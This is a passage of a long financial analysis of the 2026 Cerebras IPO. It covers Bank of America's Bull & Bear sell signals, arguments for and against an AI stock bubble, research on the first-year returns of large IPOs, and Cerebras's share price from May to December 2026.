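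Evercore also compared the strength of the rebound with that of earlier ones and, according to Benzinga, found similar strength only in 1982 and in the last phase of the internet bubble. These precedents don't consistently support selling, because 1982 was the start of a very long rise in US shares. In 1999, the Nasdaq Composite, an index of all shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange, rose 86%, and it kept rising until March 2000. It then lost 78%, which took it to about half its level at the start of 1999. Investors who sold in early 1999 eventually came out ahead, but they first missed more than a year of gains.

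Emanuel expected the rally to continue, which Benzinga's readers could not have guessed, and was not telling clients to sell. In October 2025 Evercore forecast that the S&P 500 would reach 7,750 by the end of 2026, with a 30% chance of 9,000, according to Axios' *S&P could hit 9,000 by end of 2026* (2025). Evercore advised buying after any sharp fall. In June, Liverance (2026) reported in *Wall Street Analyst Calls for S&P 500 Soaring to 9000* that Emanuel still considered 9,000 possible, partly because investors held $8 trillion in money market funds that they could spend on shares. This argument is weak, because whoever sells the shares receives the cash and the total doesn't shrink.

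### Bank of America's Bull & Bear Indicator

On 22 May, eight days after the debut, Bank of America reported that its Bull & Bear Indicator had risen from 7.8 to 8.0, reaching the threshold for a sell signal, according to *BofA's Hartnett sees sell signal for risk assets* (2026). Benzinga can't have been referring to this signal, because the indicator was still below the threshold when Benzinga published its warning.

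The indicator measures how heavily investors have already bought risky assets. It works roughly as follows:

1. The bank collects data on fund managers' holdings of shares and cash, flows of money into share funds, flows into riskier bonds, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, hedge funds' bets in futures markets, and how many of the world's stock markets are rising together.
2. It compares the data with their own history. In early August, for example, fund managers' share holdings were at the 99th percentile, flows into shares at the 97th and hedge fund positions at the 80th, as 李, in *美银牛熊指标创2021年来新高！Hartnett：坚持夏季撤退策略*, reported.
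3. It combines the results into one score from 0, for extreme pessimism, to 10, for extreme optimism.
4. A score of 8 or more is a sell signal, which lasts until the score drops below 8 again. A score below 2 is a signal to buy.

The reasoning is contrarian. When nearly everyone has already bought, few buyers are left to push prices higher, and many holders could sell on bad news. In May the score rose because investors were putting large sums into technology funds, fund managers had raised their holdings of shares by a record amount in one month, and their cash had fallen to 3.9% of their portfolios.

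The team behind the indicator, led by strategist Michael Hartnett, wrote that nobody would cut their holdings before the "historic IPOs" due later in the year. The team saw a case for taking some profits, but thought it was too early to do so.

| When | Score | Sell signal |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 8.5 | starts |
| March 2026 | 7.4 | ends |
| 22 May 2026 | 8.0 | starts |
| Late July 2026 | 9.6 | continues |
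| Early August 2026 | 9.7 | continues |
| October 2026 | 7.4 | ends |

The December signal worked. The S&P 500 fell 5% between 17 December and the end of the signal in late March, according to the bank's account, which Langer (2026) reprinted in *Finanshus*.

### How good the record is

Bank of America counted 17 sell signals since 2002, after which global shares fell by an average of 2% to 3% over two to three months. *The bulls are too bullish* (Edwards, 2025), written when the count was 16, reported that global shares had fallen by 2.4% on average and that the indicator had been right 63% of the time. The average maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a high to a later low, was 8.5% within three months. *美银：牛熊指标创2021年以来新高！* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, put the maximum drawdown at 15% to 20%, presumably in the worst cases.

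Global shares have returned very roughly 8% a year over the long run, or 2% in three months, and they fall in about a third of all three-month periods. After a sell signal they lost an average of 2.4%, about 4.5 percentage points worse than usual, and fell nearly twice as often. An indicator with no predictive power would be right at least 10 times out of 16 only about 2% of the time. The drawdowns are weaker evidence, because shares almost always fall from some high to a later low within three months.

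That 2% assumes the bank fixed its rules before it saw the results, which there are good reasons to doubt. In early 2018 the bank said a selloff had followed all 11 of the indicator's signals since 2002, according to Business Insider's *Bank of America issues its strongest sell signal yet as stocks tumble*. A record of 10 successes out of 16 can't include those 11, so the bank must have changed the indicator, the definition of a success, or both. *A contrarian indicator that flashed before the November stock plunge* (2025) reported that the bank had recently revamped the indicator. Analysts who redesign an indicator already know which past months were bad for shares, and even honest ones will tend to prefer inputs that would have predicted those months.

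In March the bank said that sell signals had ended 32 times since 2002, about twice as many times as it said they had begun. It may have been counting brief dips below the threshold or using another version of the gauge.

The indicator probably has some predictive value, since very crowded markets are plausibly more fragile. Its real advantage is likely smaller than 4.5 points, and a signal that is wrong more than a third of the time is a poor reason to sell everything.

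### What shares did after May 2026

The May signal failed or nearly failed by the bank's own timetable. Global shares were near record highs in late July, two months after the signal began. South Korea was an exception, and its main index was still 30% below its June high in October, according to 许 in *精准预测大跌的美银Hartnett：“卖出信号”已经结束*. US shares reached new records in October.

The large fall came in November, half a year after the signal. By 20 November the S&P 500 was more than 10% below its October high, a drop investors call a correction. The Nasdaq-100, which tracks the exchange's largest non-financial companies, was briefly more than 20% below its high, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026).

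The S&P 500 closed at 7,297 on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). This was about 3% lower than in mid-May. The May level is estimated from the 10% year-to-date return given in Lichtenberg's article. The index would have to rise 6% by the end of the year to reach Evercore's forecast of 7,750.

The May sell signal deserves little credit for predicting the November fall, because it ended in October, when the score dropped from 8.1 to 7.4, before the worst losses. Hartnett did better than his indicator, because he warned that the end of the signal was no reason to buy and remained defensive. An investor who sold in late May and bought back when the signal ended would probably have gained or lost little. The November figures in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) suggest that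 the S&P 500 finished October at about 7,540, close to its mid-May level.

Whether the sell signal counts as a miss or a success also depends on the version of the gauge. Bank of America still calculates the old version, which 许 reported had peaked at 8.0 on 1 September. If the bank had kept using it, the sell signal would have come more than three months later, and the November correction would have fallen within the usual three months.

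Some causes of the fall were not visible in May. *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving* (Veiga, 2026) lists doubts about AI profits, heavy borrowing, an expected rise in interest rates, election wins by candidates who had promised to restrict data centers, and the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Crowded positions may have made the reaction worse, but surveys of fund managers could not have predicted Huang's departure.

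### What a bubble is and why it is hard to recognize

Economists usually define a bubble as a price above fundamental value that lasts because buyers expect to resell at an even higher price. Fundamental value is what all the future cash that a share will bring its owner is worth today:

fundamental value = cash in year 1 ÷ (1 + r) + cash in year 2 ÷ (1 + r)² + …

Here r is the yearly return that investors require. Suppose that Marlow Kettles, the imaginary company from earlier, has a fundamental value of $20 a share but trades at $40. The other $20 is the bubble. A buyer who knows this might still pay $40 if they expect the bubble to grow fast enough. If r is 10% and the buyer sees a 20% chance that the bubble will burst within a year, the bubble part must grow by 37.5%, to $27.50, if it survives. The average outcome is then 80% of $27.50, or $22, which is 10% more than $20. People who recognize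 a bubble may therefore buy into it, but they need it to keep growing quickly to stay invested.

According to 金融界, a growing number of fund managers in Bank of America's July survey named an AI bubble as the biggest risk to markets, yet they held only 3.6% of their portfolios in cash, a record low. They may have been planning to sell before everyone else. They may also have thought that a crash was possible but unlikely, or worried about losing clients if they missed the rally.

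Nobody can observe fundamental value, because most of the cash lies far in the future. For a company that pays out all its profit, with profit growing at a constant rate g, fundamental value is next year's profit divided by (r − g), where r is the return investors require. If they require 9%, a share is worth 25 times next year's profit when growth is 5%, and 58 times when growth is about 7.3%. US technology shares traded at these multiples in May 2026 and at the peak in 2000, respectively, according to Jeff Buchbinder of the brokerage LPL Financial, whom Lichtenberg cited. Little more than two percentage points of extra long-run growth would therefore justify the higher multiple, and no one can forecast growth that precisely for decades.

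Timing is even harder to judge. Goldman Sachs noted in May that shares with strong recent gains had just had one of their sharpest rallies on record, and that returns had been weak after similar rallies in mid-1998, late 1999 and late 2021. An investor who concluded in mid-1998 that technology shares were in a bubble would have seen the Nasdaq Composite rise to about two and a half times its mid-1998 level before crashing. By late 2002 the index was well below its 1998 level, so the investor would have been right that shares were overpriced, but almost two years early.

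Even a crash doesn't prove there was a bubble. If interest rates rise or a government restricts data centers, the fundamental value of AI companies falls, and lower share prices may simply reflect that.

### The case for an AI bubble

In May, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo warned that the S&P 500 no longer spread investors' risk, because a small group of very profitable technology companies dominated it. AI companies also received nearly 87% of venture capital and accounted for about half of new investment-grade bonds, so investors who moved from shares into bonds or private companies might still be betting on AI.

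Concentration makes a fall more damaging, but it is weak evidence that prices are too high. Lichtenberg reported that the ten largest companies made up 41% of the index's value and earned 34% of its profits. On those figures, investors paid about 35% more per dollar of profit for these ten than for the other companies. That premium is not obviously excessive for companies growing much faster than the rest.

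By October Hartnett had a stronger argument, based on forecasts of the largest cloud companies' spending and cash flow. 许 reported that the forecasts he was using had these companies spending $807 billion on capital projects in 2026 and $1.16 trillion in 2027. Their free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, would be negative $63 billion in 2026 and negative $163 billion in 2027. In May, defenders of the boom could still say that these companies were paying for it out of their own earnings. That defense is much weaker if the companies have to borrow, because lenders can stop lending. The weakest borrowers were already in trouble. The price of insuring the debt of the cloud company CoreWeave implied a 63% chance of default within five years. Such prices tend to overstate the chance of default because they include a reward for taking risk, but 63% is alarming even after a large discount.

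The borrowing would matter less if revenue from AI users were growing fast enough to repay it, but that became less certain late in the year. OpenAI's annualized revenue in November was nearly 20% below its internal fourth-quarter target, according to Xinhua. If a company of OpenAI's size cut its spending, circular financing would spread the damage to other companies.

### The case against an AI bubble

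Ed Yardeni, a market strategist, agreed that share prices were soaring but argued that profits were driving them. Yardeni QuickTakes' *US MARKET CALL* attributes the rally to "fabulous earnings momentum" and the rise in the 1990s to a fear of missing out. Buchbinder's comparison supports this view, since technology shares traded at 25 times expected profit, less than half the multiple in 2000. Michael Wilson of Morgan Stanley added that profits were also growing outside the AI giants, by 16% at the median company. He forecast that the S&P 500 would end 2026 at 8,000, which would have required a gain of almost 10% in the last weeks of the year.

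This is the best argument against a bubble, but its serious weakness is that chipmakers' profits come largely from the capital spending of cloud companies and AI developers. If those customers are spending too much, chipmakers' profits are temporarily too high, and a multiple of 25 looks reasonable only because expected profits are inflated. Goldman Sachs found that, excluding AI infrastructure and energy companies, analysts' forecasts of 2027 profits had hardly changed since the start of the year. The broader growth Wilson described was real, but the improvement in forecasts came almost entirely from the AI boom.

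Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, based his argument on the technology instead. He expected "huge usage" of tools such as Anthropic's coding agent in many professions, but conceded that some shares might be overvalued. He may well be right about usage, but the internet also changed most professions, and people who bought internet shares in early 2000 still lost most of their money.

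Dan Ives, an analyst at the brokerage Wedbush, was the most enthusiastic of the well-known optimists. After Cerebras's debut, he told Bloomberg that the AI build-out was only in "the third inning" of baseball's usual nine, according to the Miami Herald. He based this partly on visits to Asia, where he saw AI demand accelerating by 20% from one quarter to the next. Even if he was right about how long demand would grow, shares could still be too expensive if their prices already reflected all of that growth.

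Ives also forecast that the Nasdaq would reach 30,000 within six to nine months, which puts the deadline between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. The Miami Herald did not specify which Nasdaq index he meant, and whether his forecast proves correct depends on the index. The Nasdaq Composite closed at 24,187 on 4 December and would have to rise 24% to reach 30,000 by mid-February.

If Ives meant the Nasdaq-100, he was right for a while. A market ticker on 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 and Dow Jones both enter correction territory* (2026) showed that index at about 25,500 on 20 November. That day it was briefly more than 20% below its high, so the high must have been above 30,000. But the forecast would have been easy, because the index was already near 29,000 when Ives spoke. That estimate is based on Buchbinder, who put the index's gain since the launch of ChatGPT at about 140%. Anyone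 who bought on Ives's advice and held until 20 November lost money on either index.

### Three separate claims about prices

Press coverage of the debut often conflated claims that the whole stock market, AI shares, and Cerebras were overpriced. Benzinga moved from the $10 trillion rally to the weight of AI companies and then to Cerebras, whose story it called the kind that "turns a narrative into a trap". The market data could not support that last step, because the $10 trillion gain was about 150 times the value of Cerebras's outstanding shares at the first day's close and would have looked the same if Cerebras had stayed private.

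The evidence that the whole market was overpriced is the weakest. In May the median company in the S&P 500 traded 13% below its high of the past year, even as the index set records. On 4 December technology shares fell by more than 3.8%, while five of the index's eleven sectors rose or held steady. These figures are hard to reconcile with a bubble in shares generally. The main worry about the rest of the market was that it would suffer if AI spending collapsed, rather than that it was too expensive.

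The case that AI shares were overpriced grew stronger between May and December, as companies borrowed more and OpenAI's growth slowed. It fell short of proof because large AI companies had real and fast-growing profits. AI shares also covered very different companies, from Nvidia, which earned large profits, to CoreWeave, which depended on lenders who doubted that it would survive.

Cerebras has to be judged on its own numbers. At the first close, it traded at about five times Nvidia's revenue multiple and had an operating loss. An investor could agree with Ives about AI and think Nvidia was cheap, yet still refuse to pay $350 for a Cerebras share. Someone who believed AI was a bubble could also have bought at $185 and sold at the opening. By 11 November, before most of the market's fall, Cerebras was about 45% below its offer price, although the S&P 500 had set a record the month before.

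## How large IPOs have performed in their first year

Three days after Cerebras's debut, the Miami Herald called the record of large IPOs "sobering". It reported that newly listed companies had trailed comparable ones by 3.6% a year over five years, and that those listed since 2010 had trailed by about 9 percentage points in their first year. IPOs as a group have done poorly, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the starting price and the benchmark.

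### What counts as the first-year return

Snowflake, a data software company, sold shares at $120 in its September 2020 IPO. The shares opened at $245, reached $319, and closed that day at $253.93. A year later they traded at about $320, while the S&P 500 had gained 32%.

| Starting price | Return after one year | Minus the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| $120.00 (offer price) | +167% | +135 points |
| $245.00 (first trade) | +31% | −1 point |
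| $253.93 (first close) | +26% | −6 points |
| $319.00 (day's high) | 0% | −32 points |

The last column is the benchmark-adjusted return, which is the share's return minus an index's return over the same period. By this measure, Snowflake beat the market by a wide margin, roughly matched it or trailed it badly, depending on when the investor bought. The result also depends on the index. For an investor who bought at the first close, the gap widens to 11 points against the Nasdaq Composite, which rose 37% that year.

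Researchers usually measure first-year returns from the first day's closing price, because anyone could have bought at about that price, whereas few investors get shares at the offer price. This also excludes the first-day return. The choice of starting price makes an unusually large difference for Cerebras. If its shares traded at the offer price of $185 a year after the IPO, investors who paid that price would have broken even, those who bought at the first close would have lost 41%, and those who bought at the first trade would have lost 47%.

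A stock's first-year return can change with the end date and the starting price. Asianet Newsable's *Will SpaceX IPO deliver strong first year returns* reports that Rivian lost 64% in its first year, which matches a fall from its $78 offer price to about $28 on 9 November 2022. The stock rose 17% the next day, reducing the loss to 58%. Measured from the closing price on its first day of trading, the loss after that rise was 67%.

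### Ritter's data on thousands of IPOs

Most press figures on long-run IPO returns come from Jay Ritter's tables. His 2025 edition covers 9,181 US IPOs from 1980 to 2023, with returns through the end of 2024. Ritter leaves out very cheap shares, banks, several kinds of fund, and American depositary receipts, which many foreign companies use to list in the United States. Every IPO counts equally, so a small software company affects the average as much as Facebook does.

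On average, these companies returned 19.4% in the three years after their first day's close, 20.2 percentage points less than the US market, or a lag of about 5% a year. Ritter puts the three-year gap at 20.5 points in a newer edition with another year of data.

New companies tend to be small and expensive relative to their assets, and established companies of that kind have also done poorly. Ritter therefore pairs each IPO with a company of similar market value that has been listed for at least five years. In a stricter comparison, he also matches the book-to-market ratio (net assets in the company's accounts divided by its market value), which halves the IPOs' three-year lag to 8.8 points.

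The table shows average first-year returns from the first close.

| IPOs from | First-year return | Minus companies of the same size | Minus companies of the same size and book-to-market ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1989 | 3.4% | −3.6 points | +2.5 points |
| 1990–1999 | 14.9% | −0.9 points | 0.0 points |
| 2000–2023 | −4.9% | −13.3 points | −9.4 points |
| 1980–2023 | 5.8% | −5.6 points | −2.5 points |

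The Miami Herald's figure of 3.6% is correct when IPOs are compared with companies of the same size. On the stricter comparison, IPOs lag by 2.1% a year over five years. The newspaper's 9-point figure is harder to confirm because Ritter's tables have no row for IPOs since 2010. The closest match is 9.4 points for 2000 to 2023. If the newspaper used that figure, it gave the wrong starting year and switched from the same-size comparison to the stricter one between two sentences.

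The starting year matters because shares of the 380 companies that listed in 2000 fell 53% on average in their first year. Without them, the average first-year return since 2000 rises from −4.9% to about +2%. IPOs from 2010 to 2023 returned roughly zero, so they could plausibly have trailed comparable companies by 9 points, but only if those companies gained about 9%.

The first-year lag has therefore occurred mostly since 2000, and a few bad years in that period account for it. The average IPO gained in its first year in 30 of the 44 years Ritter covers.

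### Whether large IPOs do worse

"Large" can refer to a company's revenue, the money it raises or its market value. Companies with more inflation-adjusted revenue have had much higher returns than companies with less over the three years after their first day's close.

| Yearly revenue before the IPO | Number of IPOs | Return | Minus the market | Minus similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 5,168 | 5.8% | −33.7 points | −17.6 points |
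| $100–500 million | 2,562 | 40.0% | −1.7 points | +6.4 points |
| $500 million and up | 1,451 | 31.3% | −4.7 points | −3.9 points |

Cerebras, with $510 million in sales, is on the border between the two better groups. The poor average for IPOs comes largely from much smaller companies, many with hardly any sales. In *Myth or Reality? The Long-Run Underperformance of Initial Public Offerings* (1997), Alon Brav and Paul Gompers similarly traced the lag mainly to small companies without venture capital backing.

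Fortune (2026) reported that Ritter considers revenue a better guide than profit. His data supports this when returns are compared with the market. Among companies with over $100 million of revenue, the profitable ones trailed the market by 3.0 points and the unprofitable ones by 2.3. When returns are compared with those of similar companies, however, the profitable ones did 11 points better than the unprofitable ones, so profit still has some value as a guide.

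IPOs in 2025 that raised less than $50 million fell 18.4% on average by the end of the year, while those that raised $100 million to $250 million gained 32.9%, according to S&P Global (2026). FX Leaders' *US IPOs Jump 13.9% in 2025* cites Bloomberg's calculation that companies that raised more than $1 billion gained 20%. That was more than the S&P 500's 16% gain for the year, but the comparison is rough because a company that listed in October had only about two months to rise or fall.

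Results are much worse when companies are ranked by market value. Reuters found that three-quarters of the 50 most highly valued IPOs of the past five years had trailed the S&P 500, according to Traders Union's *SpaceX IPO outlook highlights risk of underperforming the U.S. market*. The 50 gained 27% on average, against 53% for the index. Two chip companies, Astera Labs and Arm, had gained about 700% and 400%, while the other 48 averaged about 5%.

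These results are compatible, and size by itself has not hurt returns. A company can have a high market value because it sells a lot or because investors pay a high multiple of small sales, and a ranking by market value includes both kinds of company.

### Whether a very high revenue multiple predicts poor returns

Ritter's work on revenue multiples (price-to-sales ratios) bears most directly on Cerebras. Two very different results from it circulated in 2026, both for companies with at least $100 million of revenue and a multiple above 40. Carson Group reported that these companies lost 44.8% in three years and trailed the market by 58.5 percentage points. Charles Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* (2026), an interview with Ritter, shows a lag of only 15.4%.

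Currency's *Mind the expectation gap* (2026) gives the count behind the smaller figure. Only 14 of 4,110 companies had sold shares at more than 40 times revenue, and 12 of them trailed the market. The group's average first-day gain was 35.4%, compared with 93.6% for Carson Group's, so the two groups can't be the same. Carson Group probably calculated the multiple from the first day's closing price, which would add companies that passed 40 only because their shares jumped that day. That would explain the larger average gain.

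The smaller lag also seems to be measured from the offer price, although Schwab's note under the chart gives the starting point as the first close. In the chart, companies with multiples below 40 beat the market. But measured from the first close, all companies with this much revenue trailed the market by about 3 points on average, and the 14 with higher multiples are far too few to explain that in a group of more than 4,000.

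Buyers at the first close did badly in both results, and a rough conversion brings the two closer. The market gained 13.7% over the periods in Carson Group's figures. If it gained as much over the periods measured for the 14 companies, their shares lost about 2% from the offer price. After a first-day gain of 35.4%, that is a loss of about 27% from the first close, or 41 points behind the market.

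Cerebras belongs in the most expensive group in either version, because even its lowest multiple, at the offer price, was 78 times revenue. The cheapest companies in Carson Group's figures, those valued below 5 times revenue, trailed the market by only 1.3 points.

The main weakness of this evidence is that so many of the expensive IPOs came from 1999 and 2000. According to Ritter, the median technology IPO closed its first day at 43 times revenue in 1999 and almost 50 times in 2000, compared with about 14 times in 2025. The market gained only 13.7% in the three years after the expensive IPOs, compared with almost 40% after the average IPO, which also suggests that many of them came from the same period. Much of the 58.5-point lag may therefore be the result of a single crash. Still, it is reasonable to expect worse returns at very high multiples, because companies must grow very fast to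 justify them.

### Seven technology IPOs and SpaceX

The table includes the largest US technology IPOs of the past 15 years and some smaller ones that resemble Cerebras in business or valuation. The later share prices for Alibaba, Snowflake, Rivian, Arm and CoreWeave are rounded, and the index returns exclude dividends.

| Company and listing date | Offer price | First close | One year later | Return from offer price | Return from first close | S&P 500 |
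|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, May 2012 | $38 | $38.23 | $26.25 | −31% | −31% | +29% |
| Alibaba, September 2014 | $68 | $93.89 | $66 | −3% | −30% | −3% |
| Uber, May 2019 | $45 | $41.57 | $32.79 | −27% | −21% | +2% |
| Snowflake, September 2020 | $120 | $253.93 | $320 | +167% | +26% | +32% |
| Rivian, November 2021 | $78 | $100.73 | $33 | −58% | −67% | −15% |
| Arm, September 2023 | $51 | $63.59 | $140 | +175% | +120% | +25% |
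| CoreWeave, March 2025 (nine months) | $40 | $40.00 | $72 | +80% | +80% | +23% |
| SpaceX, June 2026 | $135 | $161 | due June 2027 | | | |

Among the six companies with a full year of trading, the median return from the first day's close was about −25%. The mean was close to zero because Arm more than doubled. Five of the six trailed the index. The median is fairly close to the 32% median first-year loss that 22V Research found for the largest IPOs on record, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Is Headed for a $1.75 Trillion IPO* (2026). Asianet Newsable, citing Stocktwits, also reports that seven of the ten largest US IPOs of the past decade fell in their first year.

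First-year returns may reveal little about a business, as three of these companies show. Facebook's shares were 31% below their offer price on the first anniversary, but they closed above it eleven weeks later, and the company went on to become one of the most valuable in the world. Uber's anniversary fell in the first months of the pandemic, when few people were taking rides. The table shows a comfortable gain for CoreWeave, but its shares traded above $180 in June 2025 and lost more than half of that value by December.

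Snowflake is the closest precedent for a large first-day jump at a very high multiple. The company kept growing, and its shares passed $400 in late 2021, but first-day buyers had paid too much. The Miami Herald reported that in May 2026, more than five years after the IPO, the shares were still below their first close.

SpaceX's IPO is a second test of the market in which Cerebras listed. SpaceX makes rockets, runs the Starlink satellite internet service and owns the AI developer xAI. It set its price at $135 a share before its executives had pitched the company to investors, instead of adjusting a range as orders came in. The price valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion, about 95 times its 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. It lost $4.9 billion that year. The underwriters later exercised their option to buy more shares, which raised the proceeds from $75 billion to $86 billion.

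Analysts disagreed about the company's value even more than they had about Cerebras's. Goldman Sachs, one of the underwriters, privately projected $474 billion of revenue by 2030, 25 times the 2025 figure. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor known for his work on valuation, valued the company at about $1.3 trillion, while Morningstar valued it at $780 billion.

SpaceX sold only about 5% of its shares, a much smaller fraction than Cerebras sold. Nasdaq had also changed its rules so that very large companies could join the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days. Funds that track the index then had to buy the shares at any price. SpaceX rose 19% on its first day, peaked within a week, and by late July had fallen about 50% from the peak. That left the shares below the offer price, unless the peak was above $270.

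The fall is consistent with the record of expensive IPOs, but it adds less evidence than it seems to. SpaceX and Cerebras listed within a month of each other and both depended on enthusiasm for AI, so both shares would fall if that enthusiasm faded.

### Why new shares might lag

Swedroe points out in *IPO Prices Boosted By Hype* that shares in young companies are risky, so investors should earn more from them on average. Returns below those of established companies are therefore a puzzle.

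One explanation is that owners sell when prices are high. They know the business better than buyers do and can wait to go public until investors will pay enough. Novel Investor's *The Hype and Hot Air Around IPOs* finds that the number of IPOs drops by about half after months in which the market falls by at least 5%. That shows owners avoid weak markets, but they might do so only because they need buyers, not because they can predict prices.

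Average first-day returns exceeded 30% in five of the years in Ritter's data: 1999, 2000, 2020, 2021 and 2022. The companies that listed in each of those years had negative average returns over the next three years and trailed the market by 31 to 79 percentage points. The evidence is weaker for Fortune's conclusion that companies listing in lean years are more likely to last. Only 38 companies went public in 2022 and 54 in 2023, and both groups trailed the market by more than 60 points. Many of these companies were tiny.

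A second explanation is that optimistic buyers set the price at first, as they may have done for Cerebras, and then results and additional shares bring it down over the following months. Some buyers may also treat new shares like lottery tickets, knowingly overpaying for a small chance of an enormous gain. According to Ritter, only 12 of the 8,883 IPOs from 1975 to 2020 returned more than 2,000% in three years from the first close.

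The third explanation, and the easiest to test, is the end of the lock-up. Most lock-ups last about 180 days, after which founders, employees and venture capital firms can sell their shares. If their selling pushes prices down, IPOs should do worse in their second six months than in their first. From 1980 to 2023, returns on IPOs stayed within 0.3 percentage points of those of companies of the same size for the first six months, then trailed by 5.6 points in the next six.

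Laura Field and Gordon Hanka found in *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (2001) that when lock-ups expired, prices fell by about 1.5% more than usual over three days and trading volume rose permanently by about 40%. The fall is surprising because investors know the date in advance, but it accounts for only part of the 5.6-point lag. Since 2000, IPOs have also trailed badly in their first six months, when most lock-ups were still in force, and over the whole period the second year was worse than the first. Lock-ups probably affect the timing of some of the fall more than its size.

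SpaceX tried to spread out the selling. Musk and other insiders must wait 366 days to sell, while earlier investors face a 180-day limit that ends around 9 December. Those investors can sell some of their shares sooner, including some after quarterly results.

### Objections to the record

Companies go public in waves, so thousands of IPOs provide far fewer independent tests. The 856 companies that listed in 1999 and 2000 all went through the same crash. The largest IPOs provide even fewer tests. If a large IPO were equally likely to rise or fall in its first year, there would be about a 17% chance that at least seven of ten fell, so Stocktwits' count could easily be due to chance. There is also no single agreed list of large IPOs. Ritter excludes depositary receipts, which removes Alibaba and Arm. Without Arm, the average lag of the companies in the table with a full year of trading grows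 from about 12 percentage points to 34.

Paul Schultz argued in *Pseudo Market Timing and the Long-Run Underperformance of IPOs* (2003) that waves of IPOs can make new listings appear to lag the market even when nobody can predict prices. Suppose newly listed shares are equally likely to beat the market by 10 percentage points or trail it by 10 each year. One company lists in the first year. If its shares beat the market, four more companies list in the second year, and if they trail it, none do.

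| Outcome | Probability | Average result per IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Good year, then good year | 25% | +10 points |
| Good year, then bad year | 25% | −6 points |
| Bad year, then no more IPOs | 50% | −10 points |

The expected average is −4 points, although each purchase had an expected result of zero. Bad years end waves of IPOs, so the largest group of IPOs often comes just before a bad year. This bias shrinks as the data covers more waves, but Ritter's 44 years of data include only a few large waves. The bias could explain a substantial part of the lag since 2000.

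The other serious objection is to the choice of benchmark. *The Dismal Track Record of IPOs* (Advisor Perspectives, 2022) summarizes a study by Hoechle, Karthaus and Schmid of almost 7,500 US IPOs from 1975 to 2014. They compared the returns with those expected from each share's sensitivity to the market, the company's size, the share's price relative to the company's assets, and its recent momentum. These four factors explained the whole lag over three to five years, so the IPOs did about as badly as older companies with the same characteristics.

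They did not explain the first two years. The unexplained lag was largest exactly one year after the IPO, at 2.4% a quarter, or a little over 9% a year. This makes the first-year lag more credible than the better-known long-run one. An investor choosing between Cerebras and an index fund may not care about the explanation, because a lag reduces their return whether or not it can be explained.

### What this says about one company

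The average lag is small compared with the differences between companies. Among 3,876 IPOs with at least $100 million of revenue, Ritter found these three-year returns from the first close.

| Three-year return | Percentage of IPOs |
|---|---|
| Loss of more than 50% | 24.5% |
| Loss of up to 50% | 22.6% |
| Gain of up to 50% | 19.2% |
| Gain of 50% to 100% | 13.5% |
| Gain of more than 100% | 20.3% |

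The mean gain was 41.7%, but the median was only about 8%, because a few companies did extremely well. Most IPOs can therefore trail the market even when the average nearly matches it. Simply Wall St's *How to spot the winners in 2026's IPOs* reports that after three years, about 64% of all IPOs trail the market by more than 10%, while 29% beat it.

A forecast for Cerebras also depends on which earlier companies it is compared with. Its revenue multiple puts it in the worst-performing group. But it belongs to two other groups that beat the market over three years: companies with venture capital backing and over $100 million of revenue, by 12 percentage points, and technology companies whose founders or other insiders held extra votes, by 14. The multiple should count for more because it depends on the price a buyer pays. Investors can already see the company's backers and voting rules and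 allow for them in that price.

For someone who bought at the first close, a reasonable estimate of the chance of trailing the market over three years was about three in four. Of the 14 companies sold at more than 40 times revenue, 12 trailed, as did three-quarters of the highly valued IPOs in Reuters' analysis and 64% of IPOs in general. The estimate is a judgment based on these rates, and it is somewhat below the first because 14 companies is a small sample. The odds were better for someone who bought at $185, who would still roughly break even if the shares fell 40% from the first close.

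The record is much less useful for predicting how far the shares would fall or when. Even stocks that eventually do well can trail the market for a long time. Ritter told Charles Schwab that Apple did so for its first 22 years as a public company.

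## What moved the share price between May and December 2026

Cerebras shares closed at $311.07 on 14 May, their first day of trading, and never closed higher. By 30 November they had fallen 68% to $99.56, although the company had twice raised its revenue forecast. An agreement with Nvidia then lifted the price to about $126 in a single morning.

### The price from May to December

Investors traded 33.5 million shares on the first day, according to YCharts' *Cerebras Systems, Inc. (CBRS)* (2026). That was almost as many as were sold in the IPO. The price fell 10% the next day. The table combines YCharts' daily prices with later prices from other price pages.

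| Date | Share price | Change from offer price | Change from first close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | $311.07 | +68% | |
| 15 May | $279.72 | +51% | −10% |
| 5 June | $201.01 | +9% | −35% |
| 18 June | $234.84 | +27% | −25% |
| 30 June | $221.00 | +19% | −29% |
| Early July | about $205 | +11% | −34% |
| 31 July | $198.71 | +7% | −36% |
| 12 August, before results | $262.06 | +42% | −16% |
| 31 August | $184.24 | 0% | −41% |
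| 30 September | $177.65 | −4% | −43% |
| 7 October | about $175 | −5% | −44% |
| 30 October | $109.18 | −41% | −65% |
| 4 November | $91.85 | −50% | −70% |
| 11 November | about $102 | −45% | −67% |
| 30 November | $99.56 | −46% | −68% |
| 1 December, morning | $126.11 | −32% | −59% |

The month-end prices through October come from Digrin's *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS)* (2026). Its November price of $88.78 must be from before the end of the month, because the last close before 1 December was $99.56. That close is calculated from Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026), which gives a price of $126.11 after a rise of 26.67% on 1 December. The October figure of $175 is also calculated, from the 47.5% loss over the 20 trading days to 4 November shown in Equibles' *CBRS · Cerebras Systems Inc* (2026).

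Most of that loss came within about two weeks. On 22 October, 每日经济新闻's *AI芯片公司Cerebras盘初跌超5%* (2026) reported that the shares had fallen 40% since listing. If that fall is measured from the offer price, the shares were trading at about $111.

InTickers' *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Stock Analysis* gave a price of $108.72 on Sunday 15 November. This is plausibly the previous Friday's price, because it is about 7% above the 11 November close and the company reported good results in between.

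Equibles puts the shares' annualized volatility at 112%, which corresponds to a typical daily move of about 7%. A one-day fall of 5% or 6% was therefore ordinary for Cerebras.

### Why the shares fell after strong results

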